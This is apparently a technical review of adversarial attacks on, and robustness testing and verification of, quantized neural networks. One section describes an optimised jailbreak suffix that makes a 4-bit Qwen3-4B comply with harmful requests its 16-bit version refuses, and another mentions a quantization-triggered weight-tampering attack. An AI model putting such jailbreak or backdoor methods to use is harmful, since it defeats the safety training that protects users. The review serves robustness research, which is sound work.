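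On 10 of 24 defences, A³ found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Some of the attacks it chose from were quite weak, and in one case a weak attack worked because it evaded a detector that caught stronger ones.

The first stage suits a network with a rounding layer, since A³ can find the layer and replace its gradient with that of the identity function without being told where the rounding is. However, A³ can only recombine techniques already in its library. Yao and colleagues concede that a fully automated method cannot yet invent a truly new attack. They therefore disagree with Tramèr and colleagues mostly about how often breaking a defence requires a new technique. Well-known techniques broke all thirteen defences in the 2020 study, which suggests that a good search could have broken a fair number of them.

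### AI agents that write attacks

An AI agent based on a language model can write new code, so it isn't limited to a fixed library. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test how well such agents break image defences on their own. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code from 46 of the papers to run. This gave them 51 real-world implementations, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

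In the published version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real-world defences. Claude Opus 4, the best single model they name, broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real-world defences.

An earlier version of the benchmark shows where agents got stuck. Their task had four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. The best agent on real-world code ran 31 of the 51 defences, got a gradient for 22, and broke 11. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious differentiable substitute. In one case the agent invented a gradient that just added up the input pixels. When it had a gradient that pointed the wrong way, it never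 found the right repair. Much of the difficulty came from outdated software, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow.

The 37% may understate the share of breakable defences that agents can break, because some of the 51 may be reasonably robust. An adversarially trained network can remain unbroken by the benchmark's criterion. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack, just over half its clean accuracy. The 37% could also overstate the agents' ability, because some of the defences already had published breaks that the models may have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving agents the attack papers, which hardly improved their results.

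Agents have improved since those tests in 2025, but the newer results concern other tasks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models, though the agents did much worse without access to a library of those methods. *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to tune and blend three known attacks for each image, and reports better transfer between architectures. Like A³, both systems build heavily on attacks that people had already invented.

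For quantized networks, it may not matter much whether an agent can invent attacks or only recombine known ones, because BPDA, logit scaling and the other repairs are already public. An agent that knows them could probably run a respectable adaptive test at low cost, given that the AutoAdvExBench trials cost an average of between \$0.51 and \$3.74 per defence. But the agents in those trials also failed on many defences because they could not get the code to run, so an agent's failure to break a network is poor evidence of robustness.

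### Robustness curves from minimum-distance attacks

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one perturbation bound, and changing the bound can change which network ranks first. In the pruning benchmark, HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA each led over a different range of bounds. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings often change with the bound. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard $L_2$ bound, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten networks they ranked moved at least two places under $L_\infty$.

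They recommend plotting the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, which a minimum-distance attack can produce in one run. Running many such attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image gives the lowest curve the collection can produce, which they call the attack frontier.

Evaluators can also use the frontier to grade a single attack. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack finds for them are 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps of 1/255, an average of 5. One attack needs 3, 4, 8 and 8 steps, an average of 5.75. The largest distance on the frontier is 8. The frontier's average is 3 below that, and this attack's average is 2.25 below it. The attack's score is therefore 2.25/3, or 0.75, and a score of 1 would mean that it matched the frontier.

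Running every attack at full length is expensive, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles. They start with none and repeatedly add whichever attack, or extra running time for an attack, raises the average score most per query. (A query here is one forward or backward pass through the network.) They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used to build them:

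| Distance | Defences on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 with 4,000 queries |
| $L_1$ (sum of all changes) | 8 of 13 with 4,000 queries, 13 of 13 with 12,000 |
| $L_\infty$ | up to 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack used as many as 7,566 queries in the $L_2$ tests, where the ensemble used fewer and was at least as strong. The advantage is less clear for $L_\infty$, the distance that most of the studies of quantized and pruned networks use.

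A curve would help compare a quantized network with its full-precision version by showing whether one is more robust at every perturbation size or the curves cross. The attacks still need to be adapted to the network, because the frontier is only the best result from a given collection of attacks, and minimum-distance attacks mostly follow gradients. If a rounding layer gives them all zero gradients, none will find a small adversarial perturbation, and the frontier will look like that of a very robust network.

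## Tests on deployed quantized models

The standard suites test networks in the software used to train them. A phone or microcontroller runs an exported version, often with integer weights and activations, and the software on the device provides no gradients. A tester can attack this version directly with queries, or attack a differentiable stand-in and try the resulting examples on the device. These two approaches have given very different results on the same 8-bit networks.

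### Eight-bit classifiers on microcontrollers

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three small image classifiers designed for microcontrollers, the cheap, low-power chips in sensors and appliances. One classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, one detects whether a person is in view (the Visual Wake Words dataset), and one identifies diseases of coffee plants. They trained each network at full precision and then rounded it to 16 or 8 bits in the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a software library for such chips. Rounding to 8 bits lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on every dataset.

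They attacked each version directly with five attacks that need no gradients from the network. ZOO and two versions of Square Attack are score-based, while the Boundary Attack and GeoDA are decision-based. They also made examples on the full-precision network and tried them on the 8-bit one. These are the accuracy figures for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Full precision, direct | 16-bit, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
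|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% | – |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, $L_2$ | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square Attack, $L_\infty$ | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

Costa and Pinto concluded that 8-bit networks are generally more robust than 16-bit and full-precision ones. But all three score-based attacks did more damage to the 8-bit network when their adversarial examples were transferred from a different network than when they attacked it directly. The difference was more than 52 points for the $L_\infty$ version of Square Attack. Costa and Pinto attributed this to gradient masking but kept their conclusion about robustness.

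ZOO's result is the clearest failure. Rounding can erase the tiny changes ZOO relies on, and its average perturbation on the 8-bit network was 0.00 by every measure, so the 87.5% is the network's clean accuracy.

The attack settings also favoured the 8-bit network. Costa and Pinto aimed for settings that pushed the full-precision network below the accuracy of random guessing, then reused them on the quantized versions. They did this partly to save engineering effort, but it means they tuned the attacks only to the full-precision network.

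### What transfer shows about the 8-bit networks

Costa and Pinto also made adversarial examples with gradient-based attacks on the full-precision network. Some barely affected the 8-bit version, while others nearly destroyed it. The size of the perturbation explains much of the difference. The table's second column shows how much each colour value would change if the attack's average $L_2$ size were spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

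| Attack on the full-precision network | Shift per colour value, in steps of 1/255 | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.4 | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8 | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 1.2 | 0.0% | 5.6% |

If the network's 8-bit input uses the same whole-number steps as an image file, a shift of 0.4 rounds back to the original value, while a shift of 0.8 rounds to a full step. Costa and Pinto's PGD results fit this explanation. As the perturbation grew, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell in jumps, while the 16-bit network's accuracy curve matched the full-precision network's.

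DeepFool's examples also left the 16-bit network with 46.1% accuracy, and 16-bit rounding hardly changes an image, so rounding the input can't be the whole explanation. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary between two classes, so even a slight difference between networks can put its example back on the correct side.

AutoAttack's examples transferred well to the 8-bit networks on all three datasets, leaving them with 9.8%, 2.2% and 9.5% accuracy, compared with 7.1%, 1.3% and 6.0% for the full-precision versions. Even these small gaps may overstate the benefit of rounding, because the attack targeted the full-precision network. AutoAttack also returns the original image when it fails, so some of the 8-bit network's correct answers may be on unaltered images.

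These results also undermine Costa and Pinto's claim that lower precision moves pictures further from the decision boundary. Costa and Pinto based this claim partly on the Boundary Attack, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average $L_2$ size of 0.19 on the full-precision network and 1.38 on the 8-bit one. But the AutoAttack perturbations that fooled the 8-bit network on most pictures averaged 0.17, or about 0.22 if rounding turned every shift into one full step. The Boundary Attack therefore stopped about six times further away than necessary on a typical picture.

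Another of Costa and Pinto's measurements looks wrong. They report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks, which would make the gradients perpendicular, and they use this figure to explain poor transfer. But the two networks had almost identical clean accuracy and responded almost identically to transferred PGD examples, so a fault in the gradient calculation seems more likely than a real misalignment.

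Costa and Pinto also tested six defences. Four change the training, and whenever one protected a full-precision network, it also protected the quantized versions. The other two clean the image before the network classifies it. Costa and Pinto tested these two only on examples made against the undefended networks, so their good results against small perturbations are weak evidence that they would withstand adaptive attacks.

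### A substitute trained from 50,000 queries

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, replied that 8-bit networks only seem robust because the usual attacks are poorly suited to them. They assume an attacker who has temporary physical access to a device, can replace the sensor's input with chosen images, and sees only the predicted label. The attacker doesn't know the network's architecture or weights, but knows that it uses 8-bit integers and has unlabelled images of the kind it classifies.

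Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 pictures to the target, recorded the labels, and trained a substitute network on them. For CIFAR-10, the substitute agreed with the 8-bit target on 82.7% to 83.8% of pictures, depending on its architecture. They then made adversarial examples for 1,000 test pictures on the substitute, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, and tried them on the target. The substitute has no rounding, so PGD can use its gradients.

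PGD examples cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a drop of 47.3 points. Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with the best score-based attack in Costa and Pinto's study, the $L_2$ version of Square Attack, which lowered accuracy by 19.7 points. On Visual Wake Words, the largest drop Huckelberry and colleagues achieved was 12.7 points, from 86.1% to 73.4%, compared with 26.4 points for Square Attack.

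The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that the 8-bit network is vulnerable to an attacker with little information. It is much less convincing as a comparison of attacks, because Huckelberry and colleagues copied the baseline figures from Costa and Pinto instead of running those attacks on their own networks. The clean accuracies (85.3% and 87.5%) and the perturbations both differ. The $L_\infty$ version of Square Attack, which lowered accuracy by only 5.2 points, used an average maximum change of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. The same attack might have lowered accuracy far more at 8/255.

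The choice of baseline matters too. Huckelberry and colleagues assume that the device reveals only labels, which rules out score-based attacks. The attacks that fit their threat model, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA, reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network to 6.5% and 13.0%, well below 38.0%. But they needed larger changes, averaging 0.08 at the most altered pixel, and many more queries. A fair test would have run them with the same bound and number of queries.

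The reply's table also leaves out Costa and Pinto's transfer results, in which AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's $L_\infty$ attack reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8% and 5.6%. Those attacks require the full-precision original, so omitting them from a comparison of label-only attacks is defensible. But the results show that other researchers had already got round the missing gradients by attacking a network without rounding, an approach Huckelberry and colleagues present as a first.

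### Counting the queries

Huckelberry and colleagues emphasise that they query the device 50,000 times in total, whereas other attacks start again for each picture. They estimate that these queries would take half an hour on their fastest board, compared with 9.3 hours for the $L_\infty$ version of Square Attack. At that board's limit of 30 pictures a second, 9.3 hours is about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 pictures. The substitute therefore saves queries only if the attacker wants to fool the device on more than about 50 pictures. For a single picture, it needs about 50 times as many queries as Square Attack.

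The count also doesn't reflect how useful the pictures are to an attacker. The attacker in this experiment queried the device with 50,000 images, as many as in the entire CIFAR-10 training set. Someone attacking a commercial product would usually have to collect similar pictures elsewhere, and the substitute model might then be worse, though Huckelberry and colleagues did not test this.

The paper also cites physical attacks as motivation, such as a sticker that hides a car from a parking camera on every visit. A single batch of queries would be very worthwhile if it produced a reusable sticker. The experiments, however, used digital changes made separately for each picture.

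### The same attack on full-precision networks

Huckelberry and colleagues also attacked the full-precision version of each network. These are the accuracy figures before and after the attack:

| Dataset and attack | 8-bit | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 85.3% → 50.0% | 84.8% → 51.1% |
| Visual Wake Words, PGD | 86.1% → 75.7% | 86.5% → 74.4% |
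| Visual Wake Words, FGSM | 86.1% → 73.4% | 86.5% → 75.5% |

The paper concludes that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, since it does worse than existing attacks on full-precision networks. But the attack performed almost equally well on quantized and full-precision networks. On CIFAR-10, the PGD results differ by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance with 1,000 images. The attack's ranking changed because Square Attack, an existing attack, works properly on a full-precision network but poorly on an 8-bit one.

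The figures indicate that eight-bit rounding makes almost no difference to how easily an attack succeeds when the attack doesn't depend on the target's own gradients or on small changes in its scores. This contradicts both the claim that rounding protects quantized networks and the claim that it creates a special weakness.

The Visual Wake Words results need similar caution. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA left every version with its full clean accuracy of about 91%, but AutoAttack's transferred examples had reduced the 8-bit version to 2.2%, so the network isn't hard to fool. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, so if it fails to lower accuracy even at full precision, something is wrong with its code or settings. Huckelberry and colleagues' suggestion that the simple boundary between two classes defeats such attacks therefore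 can't be right.

### The missing white-box test

Neither study attacked the 8-bit network with a straight-through gradient, the usual way to handle rounding. Costa and Pinto argue that the deployed format makes such an attack impossible because each layer splits its bits differently between whole numbers and fractions. The only way to compute a gradient, they say, is to convert the network back to 32-bit numbers, and they regard an attack on the converted network as another transfer attack.

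The software on the chip can't supply a gradient, but a tester can run an equivalent network elsewhere. The model file contains the scaling factors, and Costa and Pinto's own white-box attacker has access to them. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an emulation of 8-bit TensorFlow Lite arithmetic that stores the rounded values as 32-bit numbers. A tester could attack such an emulation with a straight-through gradient.

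*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* also raises the objection that straight-through gradients may be misleading. The concern is most serious at one or two bits. With the 256 levels of 8-bit quantization, the rounded network stays much closer to a smooth one, so the gradient estimate should usually be good enough to guide an attack.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, showed that it is practical to make differentiable copies of deployed models. They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite format. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them into a form that supplies gradients, while their tool converted 226.

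To measure how faithful the copies were, they gave each pair of models 100 random inputs. The average difference in output was usually below 0.1% of the output range, though it reached 8% for some models. On nine image classifiers, the accuracy of copy and original differed by at most 1.36 points. The copies of quantized models aren't exact, because the conversion keeps the scaling and clipping of activations but leaves out the rounding.

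Attacks built on the copies succeeded against the original models 89.03% of the time. Attacks built on substitutes found or trained by earlier methods succeeded 10.23% of the time, even with perturbations a hundred times larger. The gap shows how much an imperfect substitute can weaken an attack, but it doesn't measure the effect of quantization, because not every model in an app is fully 8-bit. Huckelberry and colleagues' substitute disagreed with its target on about one picture in six, so the network's true robust accuracy is probably well below the reported 38.0%.

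### Random prompt changes and code models

Attacks on language models change words instead of pixels, and testers need another way to decide whether the model has failed. Code is convenient because tests give a clear pass or fail. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used this criterion to compare 12 code-writing models, with 350 million to 33 billion parameters, to their quantized versions.

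They changed the prompts in three ways. One method capitalised up to five random letters, another replaced random words with synonyms, and the third translated the prompt into German and back. They then compared how much each version's pass rate fell:

$$\text{RRS} = \frac{a_o - a_o'}{a_q - a_q'},$$

where $a_o$ and $a_q$ are the pass rates of the original and quantized models on unaltered prompts, and $a_o'$ and $a_q'$ are their pass rates on altered ones. A score above 1 means that the quantized model lost less.

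Across the study's 126 cases, the quantized model was more robust in 65 (51.59%) and the original in 54 (42.86%), with the rest tied. If quantization made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Several cases also reuse the same problems with more thorough tests, and this overlap weakens the evidence further.

The paper's conclusion gives a different figure, 59.72%, which matches the 43 out of 72 cases from two versions of the MBPP benchmark. On the two versions of HumanEval, the original model was more robust in 29 cases and the quantized model in 22. Model size also mattered, as several of the larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama, were mostly more robust without quantization.

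Ratios of small drops can also be misleading. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 6 could mean that the original model failed six more problems and the quantized model failed one more. The score also doesn't adjust for different starting points, although Fang and colleagues say it does. If an original model falls from 50% to 40% and a quantized one from 20% to 12%, the score is 1.25, which favours the quantized model even though it lost 40% of its correct answers and the original lost 20%. The lack of adjustment probably had little effect on their average results, since quantization lowered clean pass rates by only 0.36 points at eight bits and 1.19 at four.

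Fang and colleagues call the prompt changes adversarial attacks, but they chose them at random with a fixed seed rather than searching for changes that would make either model fail. The results therefore show how the models handle ordinary variation in how people write prompts, not how well they resist an attacker. Nasr and colleagues' re-test of language-model defences showed how large the difference between the two can be.

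Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the models' weights and found that quantized models usually tolerated more of it. An attacker who can only write prompts can't change the weights. The comparison may also be unfair, because they added noise only to parameters that have gradients, and quantization software often freezes the rounded weights so that they have none. Much of the quantized model may therefore have received no noise.

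### An attack optimised for a 4-bit model

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) optimised an attack to target a quantized model. They studied Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, in its original 16-bit form and with its weights rounded to four bits. They looked for a single piece of text that, when added to a harmful request, would make the 4-bit model comply while the 16-bit model refused.

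Their attacker changes only the prompt. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a different threat, in which an attacker tampers with the weights before release so that the model behaves well until someone quantizes it.

The software that runs the 4-bit model can't supply gradients, so Agnihotri and colleagues optimised the text on a stand-in that stores the rounded weights as 16-bit numbers. They checked that these weights were identical, bit for bit, to those the 4-bit model uses when it converts its weights back for calculation. The stand-in is therefore a much closer match than a substitute trained on the target's answers. They took all their reported measurements on the real 4-bit model, so any remaining difference in arithmetic could have weakened the attack but not inflated the results.

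They optimised the text on 24 requests and tested it on 426 others. Two judges scored the answers. One is a language model trained to classify whether an answer fulfils the request. The other searches for typical refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as compliance. The table shows compliance rates on the held-out requests.

| Judge and condition | 16-bit | 4-bit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
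| Language model, no added text | 35.92% | 44.13% | 8.22 points |
| Language model, with added text | 32.63% | 46.24% | 13.62 points |
| Refusal phrases, no added text | 38.26% | 46.24% | 7.98 points |
| Refusal phrases, with added text | 44.60% | 80.05% | 35.45 points |

The two judges' results nearly match without the added text, but with it, the gap between the two precisions is 13.62 points under one judge and 35.45 under the other. Adding the text raised the 4-bit model's count of compliant answers by 144 under the phrase judge but by only nine under the language-model judge. Most of the new "compliant" answers evidently opened in a cooperative tone without providing what was requested. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of 4-bit answers beginning with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37.

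Agnihotri and colleagues note that this result is expected, because they rewarded the attack for a cooperative opening and not for harmful content. That objective is the language-model equivalent of an inconsistent loss. The 13.62-point gap is the better estimate of the difference in harmful compliance. The gap was 8.22 points before the attack, and the added text widened it by 5.4 points, mostly because the 16-bit model refused more often.

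The attack also rewarded refusals by the 16-bit model, so it is unsuitable for ranking the two models. A fair comparison would optimise a separate text against each model, with the same effort, and compare the results. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for text that works only on the 16-bit model. They did show that a developer who tests a prompt on the 16-bit model and finds it harmless can't assume it is harmless on the 4-bit version.

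Even the starting level of compliance depends on how it is measured. The attack experiment used 426 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The 16-bit model initially complied with 35.92% of them and the 4-bit model with 44.13%. In a separate test on 300 requests from the same collection, with example answers in the prompt and a third judge, the rates were 14.67% and 19.00%. A gap of 4.33 points on 300 requests could easily be chance, and Agnihotri and colleagues neither repeated the test with different random seeds nor calculated confidence intervals.

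Precision alone doesn't determine the result either. In that test, an 8-bit version and a version made with AWQ, another quantization method, both complied slightly less often than the 16-bit original. On DeceptionBench, which tests willingness to help with deception, all three quantized versions complied more often than the original, and the 4-bit version's rate rose by 11 points to 53.67%. All these tests used one family of models.

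### When incoherent answers count as compliance

Heavy quantization can damage a model so badly that it produces nonsense. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with 4-bit weights, answered one request for an insult by repeating variations of the same meaningless sentence. Such an answer contains no refusal, so a judge may count it as compliance even though it gives the user nothing harmful.

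The study estimated how often the model's answers were incoherent by counting those in which more than 30% of three-word sequences were repeats. Among 450 SORRY-Bench answers, the incoherent share rose from 3.11% at 16 bits to 42% at four bits. Measured compliance also rose, from 56.67% to 77.56%, which looks like a collapse of the model's safety training.

The two 4-bit figures limit how much of that rise could be real. Only 58% of the answers were coherent, so at least 19.56 points of the 77.56% must come from incoherent answers. If all the incoherent answers counted as compliance, coherent compliance was only 35.56%. The true figure is therefore between 35.56% and 58%, compared with 53.56% to 56.67% for the 16-bit model. Quantization may have raised coherent compliance by up to about 4 points or lowered it by up to about 21.

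Incoherence can make a model look more robust in other tests. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B passed only 9.15% of HumanEval problems, compared with 41.46% at 16 bits. A score based on how far the pass rate falls, like the one Fang and colleagues used, would favour such a model because it has few correct answers to lose. Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage entirely, because they compare the probabilities of fixed answers and don't require the model to generate text. On four of these tests, the same 4-bit model's accuracy changed by only about three to five points.

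## Proofs of robustness for quantized networks

None of the tests on deployed models could show that a model was robust, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. A mathematical proof can show robustness for one image at a time. Quantized networks suit exact proofs because a solver can reason about whole-number arithmetic without approximating it, but the networks need to be small or specially trained.

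### Certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image makes the network misclassify it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it proves every true robustness claim. An exact verifier is both, though it may take too long to be useful. An incomplete verifier is usually faster but may return "unknown" for a robust image.

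*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a sound verifier proves robust. All these images count towards robust accuracy, so certified accuracy bounds it from below, as an attack result bounds it from above:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \leq\ \text{RA}(f)\ \leq\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and an attack fools it on 30 of those. Its accuracy under attack is 60%. If a verifier proves 45 of the remaining 60 images robust and runs out of time on the other 15, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and more computing time can raise the lower bound. An exact verifier that finishes on every image gives the true value.

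*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so all known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that verifying quantized networks is at least as hard, specifically PSPACE-hard, when the conditions on inputs and outputs are written in bit-vector logic. The practical advantage of quantization is that mature solvers already exist for problems about bits and integers.

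### A binary network as a logic problem

A neuron in a binary network adds some inputs, subtracts others and compares the total with a threshold. If the inputs are 0 or 1, subtracting $x$ is the same as adding $1-x$ and raising the threshold by one. Every neuron therefore counts how many of its conditions hold:

$$y = 1 \iff l_1 + l_2 + \dots + l_n \geq k,$$

where $l_i$ is $x_i$ if the weight is +1 and $1-x_i$ if it is −1.

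Take a network with three black-or-white pixels and two neurons:

$$A = 1 \iff x_1 + (1-x_2) + x_3 \geq 2, \qquad B = 1 \iff x_1 + x_2 + (1-x_3) \geq 2.$$

The network answers "yes" if at least one neuron outputs 1. For the image (1, 0, 1), the counts are 3 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, so the answer is "yes". Suppose the attacker may flip one pixel. An adversarial example needs both neurons to output 0, and a solver can rule this out in two steps:

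1. Try $x_1 = 1$. $A$ outputs 0 only if its other two terms are 0, so $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. But then $B$'s count is 3 and $B$ outputs 1. So $x_1$ must be 0.
2. Setting $x_1$ to 0 uses up the only flip, so $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$. $A$'s count is then 2 and $A$ outputs 1, which is another contradiction.

The network is therefore robust to one flip on this image but not to two, since (0, 1, 1) gives each neuron a count of 1 and changes the answer to "no".

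A satisfiability (SAT) solver works the same way on a much larger scale. It tries a value, derives the consequences, and turns each contradiction into a new rule that excludes similar choices. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) extends this method to pixels with more than two levels. A pixel that can take any level from $a$ to $b$ is written as $a + t_1 + \dots + t_{b-a}$, where the $t$s form a thermometer encoding.

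### Integer programming and combinatorial attacks

An integer program can describe the same network with linear inequalities. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum $a$ always lies between $L$ and $U$, and $h$ is its output, 0 or 1. Two inequalities tie them together:

$$a \leq U h, \qquad a \geq L(1-h).$$

If $h = 0$, the sum must be zero or negative, and if $h = 1$, it must be zero or positive. Solvers usually start by letting $h$ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but the answer loose. If the bounds on the sum are $L = -100$ and $U = 100$, setting $h = 0.5$ allows any sum from −50 to 50. The solver then has to split the problem into many cases to recover the exact answer.

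In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina used such a program to find the change to an input that most favours a chosen wrong class. They tested networks with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons on pictures of digits and clothing. With the change bounded by 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds on average for two layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. At larger bounds, most runs reached the time limit.

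They therefore also wrote a faster attack, IProp, which solves one layer at a time. It finds the outputs of the last hidden layer that would most favour the wrong class, then searches for outputs of the previous layer that would produce as many of these as possible, and so on back to the pixels. Each round targets changes in only a few neurons, because a small change to the picture is unlikely to produce a completely different pattern of outputs.

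IProp beat iterated FGSM on nearly all the networks, so the gradient attack had missed adversarial examples. But iterated FGSM was a weak baseline, and Gupta and Ajanthan's scaled gradient attack later beat IProp. Even fully solving the integer program gave only part of a robustness proof, because Khalil and colleagues targeted one wrong class per image, and a proof has to rule out all nine wrong classes.

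### How far PGD was from the exact answer

Jia and Rinard verified binary networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual bound of 8/255. Their larger network has four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, with about 62,000 neurons for a CIFAR-10 image, though roughly 90% of its weights are zero. They trained it adversarially with PGD in four ways, which differ mainly in how they replace the zero gradient of the binary activations. They used the same replacement in the PGD test.

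| Replacement gradient | Clean | PGD | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through, zero for large inputs | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Slope of tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Slope of tanh, steepness tuned during training | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
| Same, plus examples found by the verifier | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

In the first row, PGD overstated robust accuracy by a factor of two, even though it had a usable gradient. It also ranked the second network slightly above the third, although the third was more than five points better. A difference of a few points under PGD is therefore weak evidence about which of two binary networks is more robust.

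Full-precision networks can have the same problem. Jia and Rinard quote earlier results at 8/255 for a smaller full-precision network that had 26.78% accuracy under PGD. The verifier proved 20.27% of images robust and ran out of time on 2.47%, so PGD overstated robust accuracy by at least four percentage points.

The earlier results also let us compare binary and full-precision networks of the same shape. For full-precision networks, the lower end of each range in the table is the share of images proven robust, and the upper end adds the undecided images.

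| Dataset and bound | Small, binary | Small, full precision | Large, binary | Large, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.29% | 94.33–94.38% | 91.68% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.42% | 80.68–81.70% | 77.59% | 59.6–83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.13% | 45.93–47.79% | 30.49% | 41.4–51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.93% | 20.27–22.74% | 22.55% | 19.8–25.2% |

Jia and Rinard describe the results as comparable in most cases, but the full-precision network was more robust in six of the eight comparisons, and the other two are unresolved because some images were undecided. The small binary network was about 20 points behind the full-precision one at 2/255. This supports Gupta and Ajanthan's finding that binarization reduces robustness, with evidence that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. But the training methods differed, the binary networks also had lower clean accuracy,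 and the large full-precision networks were tested on only 1,000 images.

Verification was far faster for the binary networks. The large binary CIFAR-10 network took 0.18 seconds per image at 8/255, compared with 422 seconds for its full-precision counterpart. Much of this speed came from training the network to be easy to verify. A penalty on high neuron thresholds cut the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds. It also lowered clean accuracy from 53.91% to 35.17%, but raised accuracy under PGD from 15.32% to 24.69%.

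### Fixed-point networks and the number of bits

A network with several bits per number needs a different encoding. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) represent each number as a string of bits and each neuron as the operations a chip would perform: multiply, add, shift right to drop surplus fractional bits, add the bias, and clip the result. A solver for bit-vector logic then searches for an input that violates the robustness condition.

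More bits do not always make a network more robust. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If the boundary between two classes is at 0.3, the two-bit version gives a different class from the one-bit and three-bit versions. An image can therefore be robust at two precisions and vulnerable at one between them.

Giacobbe and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 890 neurons, rounded after training to between 6 and 10 bits. They allowed each pixel to change by one step of 1/255 for 200 images and two steps for another 100. These are the results for the 244 images on which every method finished:

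| Bits | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust at full precision only | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

The fourth column shows how often a proof about the full-precision network would have been wrong for the quantized one. Most of the 25% at 6 bits comes from ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. The 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the images before any attack, and an attacker could change its answer on only another 3.7%, so at least 21 of the 25 percentage points must come from images it already got wrong.

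The gap between clean and robust accuracy ranged from 2.9 to 5.3 points across bit widths, with no clear trend, and was 3.3 points at full precision. Rounding this network to 8 bits had little effect on its robustness to very small input changes, which agrees with the results of the transfer attacks on 8-bit microcontroller networks.

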